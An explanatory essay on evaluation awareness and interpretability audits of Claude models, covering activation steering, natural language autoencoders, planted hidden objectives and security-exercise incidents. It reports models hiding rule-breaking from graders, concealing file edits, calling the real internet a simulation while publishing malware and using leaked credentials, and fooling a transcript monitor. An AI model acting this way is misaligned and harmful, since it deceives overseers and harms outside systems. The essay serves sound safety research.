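Guardrails and monitors work while people are using a model. Before release, developers also audit the model, which mostly means putting it in invented situations and recording what it does. The results can mislead if the model behaves better in a test than it would in real use.

In 2025, evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicated the audits of two Anthropic models. Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 4.5 its most aligned model yet, meaning the closest to behaving as its developers intended. But Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained its low rate of deception, according to Fortune (2025). For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt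 murder or frame someone for a crime. Haiku had often said that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it didn't say so.

An auditor who has only the text can count how often a model says it recognises a test. Anthropic's researchers used activations to find out how often a model recognises one without saying so.

### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

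The researchers first looked for features that had grown stronger during Sonnet 4.5's training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that these included features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". The features were active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

The researchers then steered the model away from such representations. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the steering directions came from features of a sparse autoencoder and from pairs of prompts in which one calls a scenario fiction and the other calls it real. When the researchers suppressed these directions, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

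Any change to the activations can disturb a model in unrelated ways, so more misbehaviour after steering doesn't prove that awareness had been restraining the model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also describes an analysis that avoids this problem by leaving the activations alone. The researchers collected the model's responses to artificial scenarios that invited misbehaviour, excluded those that mentioned a test, and checked whether the features could separate good behaviour from bad in the rest. The features did so slightly better than chance, even when measured on the prompt alone. Awareness therefore seems to explain only a small part of the variation in behaviour.

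Anthropic doesn't know how the effect works. The model may not be acting strategically, since recognising a test might just remind it of its ethical principles. Whichever way the researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and usually better. The tests probably made the model look somewhat better than it was, but much of its improvement over earlier models seems real. Zvi reaches a similar conclusion from behaviour alone in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, noting that the model also improved on tests it had no way to distinguish from real use.

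This is a good example of internal information adding to an audit. Counting Sonnet 4.5's remarks about being tested would have shown that it often recognised tests, but not how it might behave when it didn't. Steering gave a rough estimate of that behaviour. The scenarios were still artificial, however, and Anthropic concedes that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would not be enough to predict its behaviour in real use.

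The problem has grown since then. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, the company has found only modest effects on behaviour.

### Turning activations into sentences

To steer a model away from a concept, researchers must already suspect that the concept matters. A tool that describes activations in ordinary language could show them things they hadn't thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one at Anthropic out of two language models. A verbaliser receives one activation vector, h, and writes a description, z. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector:

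z = verbaliser(h)

ĥ = reconstructor(z)

Training reduces the squared distance |h − ĥ|² between the original vector h and its reconstruction ĥ. The reconstructor works only from the description, so the verbaliser has to include whatever matters most for rebuilding the vector. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer match.

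Both models start as copies of the model under study, and the verbaliser receives the activation in place of one token in its prompt. Without further training, the copies produced nonsense, because a language model has never received one of its own middle-layer activations as an input. The researchers therefore began with a preliminary round of training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and list what a language model would probably be using to predict the next word, then trained both models on those lists and the matching activations.

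They measured progress by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of ĥ) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

If guessing the mean would give an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the fraction of variance explained is 0.7. This fraction was 0.3 to 0.4 after the practice stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. Even the best of these autoencoders therefore left about a fifth of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows whether the missing part matters. Sparse autoencoders also discarded information in Google DeepMind's test, and that information mattered on unfamiliar prompts.

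Descriptions of a model's internals can suggest causes that researchers then confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. In one case, they did so before the user had mentioned vodka, which was the first obvious clue. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

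Descriptions can also give evidence about a model's motives. When told not to use macros in a task, Claude Mythos Preview used one anyway and added a variable to its code declaring that it hadn't. The descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead a grader, an aim that the model's written output never mentioned. In another case, the model gave itself permission to edit a file, removed the evidence and described this as tidying up. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and that a description called the step a cleanup to avoid detection. In both cases, a careful reader could have found the broken rule in the text, and the activations added evidence about why the model broke it.

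### How a readable description can be false

The training does not reward a description for being true, and it does not penalise the verbaliser for a false detail if the reconstructor still gets close to the original vector. The descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model had been reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

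Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another Claude model to check such claims against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true than one that appeared once. Deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to show whether a particular claim was true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and distrust the details.

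The descriptions seem to carry most of their information in the ordinary meaning of their words. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French all made little difference to the reconstruction. These changes should have ruined the reconstruction if the two models had developed a private code, in which the words carried information that a human reader would miss.

These checks all concern claims that people can compare with a text. Claims about what the model believes or intends can't be checked this way, and the researchers acknowledge that their figures don't cover such claims. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it might draw a conclusion from an activation that the original model never drew. A linear probe is much less able to do this because it can only add up numbers.

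One way to test a claim about a model's belief is to edit the belief and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked for an odd number. It nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random vector had less effect, which makes a general disturbance a less likely explanation. The effect was fragile, however. Small changes to the prompt altered the model's answers, and the original behaviour didn't seem to occur in the version of the model that customers use.

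In a similar experiment, editing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-written poem changed the rhyme that followed, but only about half the time.

### Unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

During the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to look for evaluation awareness that the model never stated. One test gives the model information that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, creating an opportunity for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to use blackmail and didn't mention a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

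For a systematic count, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if a language model judged that at least one of its descriptions did. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports measurements of the model's awareness of being tested, taken on seven tests of alignment and nine of ability. Measured awareness exceeded 5% in 10 of the 16 tests. In seven of those 10, the model never stated any awareness, and stated awareness exceeded 5% only in the blackmail test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, measured awareness was 26%, compared with under 1% in conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

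The researchers chose 5% because they had found awareness in two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude to write code, and they treated that 4% as noise. Two cases out of 50 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so a test with a rate just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. Both flags are understandable, since the transcripts were conversations about designing tests. The figure for user conversations, under 1%, is more reassuring. Counting a transcript as aware after one hit among its 50 descriptions makes false alarms more likely. An error on one description in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, but errors that common would have shown up in the user conversations too.

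The percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. In the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model mentioned a test in its responses, partly because a sample of 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long can easily miss the sentence that mentions it. Even tokens next to such a sentence often had descriptions with no sign of awareness. On programming problems, some flagged descriptions only named the benchmark, and a model may recognise a familiar kind of problem without taking that as a reason to behave well.

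Nobody can observe a model's belief directly, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed as expected when they made a scenario look more like a test or less like one. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to sound more natural, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

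They also steered the model towards and away from the idea of being tested, and its measured awareness rose and fell accordingly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if engineers add a direction that represents "this is a test" to the activations, a tool that describes activations might well output text about tests, whether or not the model's own processing would have put that idea there.

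A much simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. The researchers prefer activations because the question might lead the model to put together clues it had missed while answering, and because a deceptive model might lie. Both concerns are reasonable, but asking would still be a useful comparison, especially since asking models whether they had lied worked about as well as probes in the tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues.

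Researchers can also train a model to answer questions about an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question could move the scores by 10% either way. The model can also use the question to guess the answer. The verbaliser receives the same general instruction every time, so an unprompted mention of Russian or of a test is better evidence.

### Finding a planted objective

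When an audit of an ordinary model finds something suspicious, nobody can check the finding against a known answer. So researchers deliberately give a model a hidden objective and ask people to find it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes an exercise of this kind at Anthropic, the company he runs. One team planted a problem, several others investigated, and more than one of them succeeded. Some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools. This shows the tools can help, but those teams might also have succeeded without them.

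Automated investigators can repeat such an audit many times with different tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which other Anthropic researchers had planted an objective. Its training included invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly favour, from chocolate in recipes to answers that don't recommend seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal this.

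The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the original study. It could always talk to the target model. To succeed, it had to find the underlying cause of the target's odd habits, not just list them. The cause was that the target had learned that these habits exploited known errors in reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the natural language autoencoder | Effect of a sparse autoencoder |
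|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the cause | No reliable gain |
| First-stage documents only, including the invented study | No gain, as searching the text already worked well | No reliable gain |
| Everything | Agents succeeded more often | No reliable gain |

In earlier work, automated agents needed a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, including the invented documents. It was therefore unclear whether the autoencoder revealed anything about the model or only gave the agents an indirect way to search the documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both of their tools on general text without those documents, so in the first row the agents could only have learned about the study from the model itself. A typical successful agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found the habit labelled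 as a known bias of reward models.

The second row shows that the agents' success depended heavily on which data they could search. When they could search the documents that contained the invented study, they often found it almost immediately by typing "reward model". They did worse with all the training data than with these documents alone, because they spent most of their time searching the later-stage data. An auditor who has the right documents and a good guess about where to look may not need activations. The activations were most useful when the incriminating data was missing or hard to find.

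The exercise was easier than a real audit in some ways. The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already located the model's representation of reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not the wider concept. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The planted objective also had a name and a literature, so a description could identify it in a few words. An objective that emerged by accident during training might have neither.

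The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought earlier rules had undervalued. The change is defensible, but it favours the tool they were testing. The autoencoder mainly helped the agents explain odd habits they had noticed, and did not significantly increase the number they found.

### When Claude mistook the real internet for a test

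Evaluation awareness usually worries people because a model might behave better when it thinks it is being tested. In 2026 Anthropic found cases of the opposite problem, where Claude models called the real world a simulation and used this to justify causing harm.

The models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's systems. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, and a later search found a fourth. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Mythos 5 repeatedly called all this a simulation in its written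 reasoning.

In its first report, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation. In its later alignment assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what it wrote. The later work added experiments on the transcripts and two tools for reading activations, the natural language autoencoder and the "template lens". The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the ones that usually come before a given word.

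| Method applied to Mythos 5 | Result | Needs activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading its reasoning during the incident | Clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in 1% of actions | No |
| Showing the same evidence to fresh copies, one piece at a time | Judged 79% of it to come from real systems | No |
| Asking mid-task about real-world harm, then asking again in a "private" note | Acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, then 27% | No |
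| Template lens, where the text called the environment simulated | Words of uncertainty elevated at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a comparison | Yes |
| Natural language autoencoder, where the text called the environment simulated | Descriptions suggested it was real in 44 of 234 actions (19%) | Yes |
| Natural language autoencoder, on answers denying harm | Repeated signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | Yes |

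The activation results point the same way as the others, but they are the weakest in the table, and Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own. Anthropic also notes an innocent explanation for the last row, which is that the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text.

The 19% figure has a similar problem. The verbaliser begins as a copy of the model under study, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence as real. The verbaliser might therefore have inferred that the evidence was real from an activation that contained real web addresses, even if Mythos 5 had not. The descriptions can also use the word "real" in a weaker sense. One mentions a real checkout page with a one-dollar payment button, which might mean only that the page had loaded properly.

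A better comparison comes from another incident, in which an unreleased research model broke into an outside company's systems during the same kind of exercise. The researchers later asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 answers, it wrote that it would stop but then carried on, and ten of these showed repeated signs of rationalisation. Answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and did stop showed no reliable sign of it. But there can have been at most 15 such answers to this question, and even if repeated signs were as common among them as among the 210, a group of 15 would contain none about half the time.

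In the most informative experiment, the researchers returned Mythos 5 to the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package, and added clues to the transcript that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but was just as likely to go ahead. A line stating that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route. So its stated belief in a simulation doesn't explain its behaviour very well, and Anthropic could establish this by rerunning the model on edited transcripts, without interpreting its activations.

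Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The other methods do not yet have a record that would justify relying on them instead, even after an incident in which the written reasoning was very misleading.

The audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a security exercise with conflicting signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution. They did detect a fainter sign in one of the two versions of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had trained. That version, trained without certain exercises that teach a model to accept failure and respect boundaries, did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found it more useful than the other version, so Anthropic released it, a decision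 the company now considers a mistake.

Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to interpret the tests that Anthropic has added since. In 150 simulated runs of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the results don't show what they would do on the real internet.

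Anthropic's ordinary cyber safeguards, which testers switch off for such exercises, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. These classifiers flagged more than 40% of the actions in each transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet. They can stop an attack without anyone having to determine what the model believed. A monitor given the full transcript flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify them as allowed. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half.

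### What a clean reading proves

Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI, a check with a high probability of revealing tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with many other flaws. He argues that behaviour is unreliable evidence of deceit, because a deceptive model may also deceive the auditor. He compares asking a model about its intentions to asking people whether they are terrorists. In his essay, he set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and said he would bet strongly on a true MRI for AI within five to ten years. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

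Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doubts that current approaches, whether or not they use internals, will produce highly reliable checks on systems much more capable than people. According to a summary of his argument, interpretability methods produce errors, there is no known right answer to check their results against, and they have difficulty proving that deception is absent. He does not think testing behaviour is safer, since a sufficiently intelligent system could get round such tests. He recommends combining several imperfect checks, including interpretability.

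The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, because Amodei also describes the scan as something to use alongside other methods. They differ on how much a clean result could prove. Suppose that auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that their tool never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance becomes

0.1 × (miss rate) / [0.1 × (miss rate) + 0.9]

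The chance falls to about 0.6% if the tool misses 5% of hidden objectives, but only to about 4% if it misses 40%. The result depends on a miss rate that nobody has measured for objectives that arise by accident. Researchers can measure it for objectives they plant, but this takes many models. Even a tool that found all 20 planted objectives could have a miss rate as high as 14%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, and that figure would apply only to objectives like the planted ones.

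Natural language autoencoders may also systematically miss some information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model might hold some information in a form it cannot put into words. For example, a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods could detect it in the activations.

An audit that finds a problem is easier to use than one that finds nothing, because it gives people something to check. Researchers traced the odd mentions of Russian to faulty training data, which anyone with access could inspect. A finding that nobody can confirm may convince few people. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubts that anyone could persuade others that a model is deceptive without evidence from its behaviour.

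Computing power also limits how much of a model's activity an internal audit can cover. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens per activation, which makes it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for incidents, it ran a simple scan for signs of internet access, then had a language model read the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. An autoencoder could have examined only a tiny part of that material, so the search had to rely on the transcripts' text to select which ones to examine.

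### What outside auditors can examine

Nearly all the evidence in this section about Claude's activations comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. Outsiders can check some of the company's conclusions. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage, with access to unpublished evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the overall level of risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence.

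Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four security incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic's description of the agreement doesn't mention activations. The company has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, which shows the model's reasoning and actions, but readers can't recover the activations from it.

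Outside researchers can practise on open models, for which Anthropic has released its code and several trained autoencoders. To build an autoencoder for Claude, they would need the model's weights or a developer willing to train it for them. If the developer trained it, they would have to trust the developer's choice of layer and training data. The planted-objective exercise showed that the choice of layer can determine whether the autoencoder finds anything.

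Anthropic recommended in 2025 that audits of internals become a standard part of safety testing before release. Amodei thought it was too early for governments to require them, because it wasn't clear what companies should have to do. He preferred a rule requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. Outsiders would then know which internal checks a company had run, but they would still need access to the model to repeat them.
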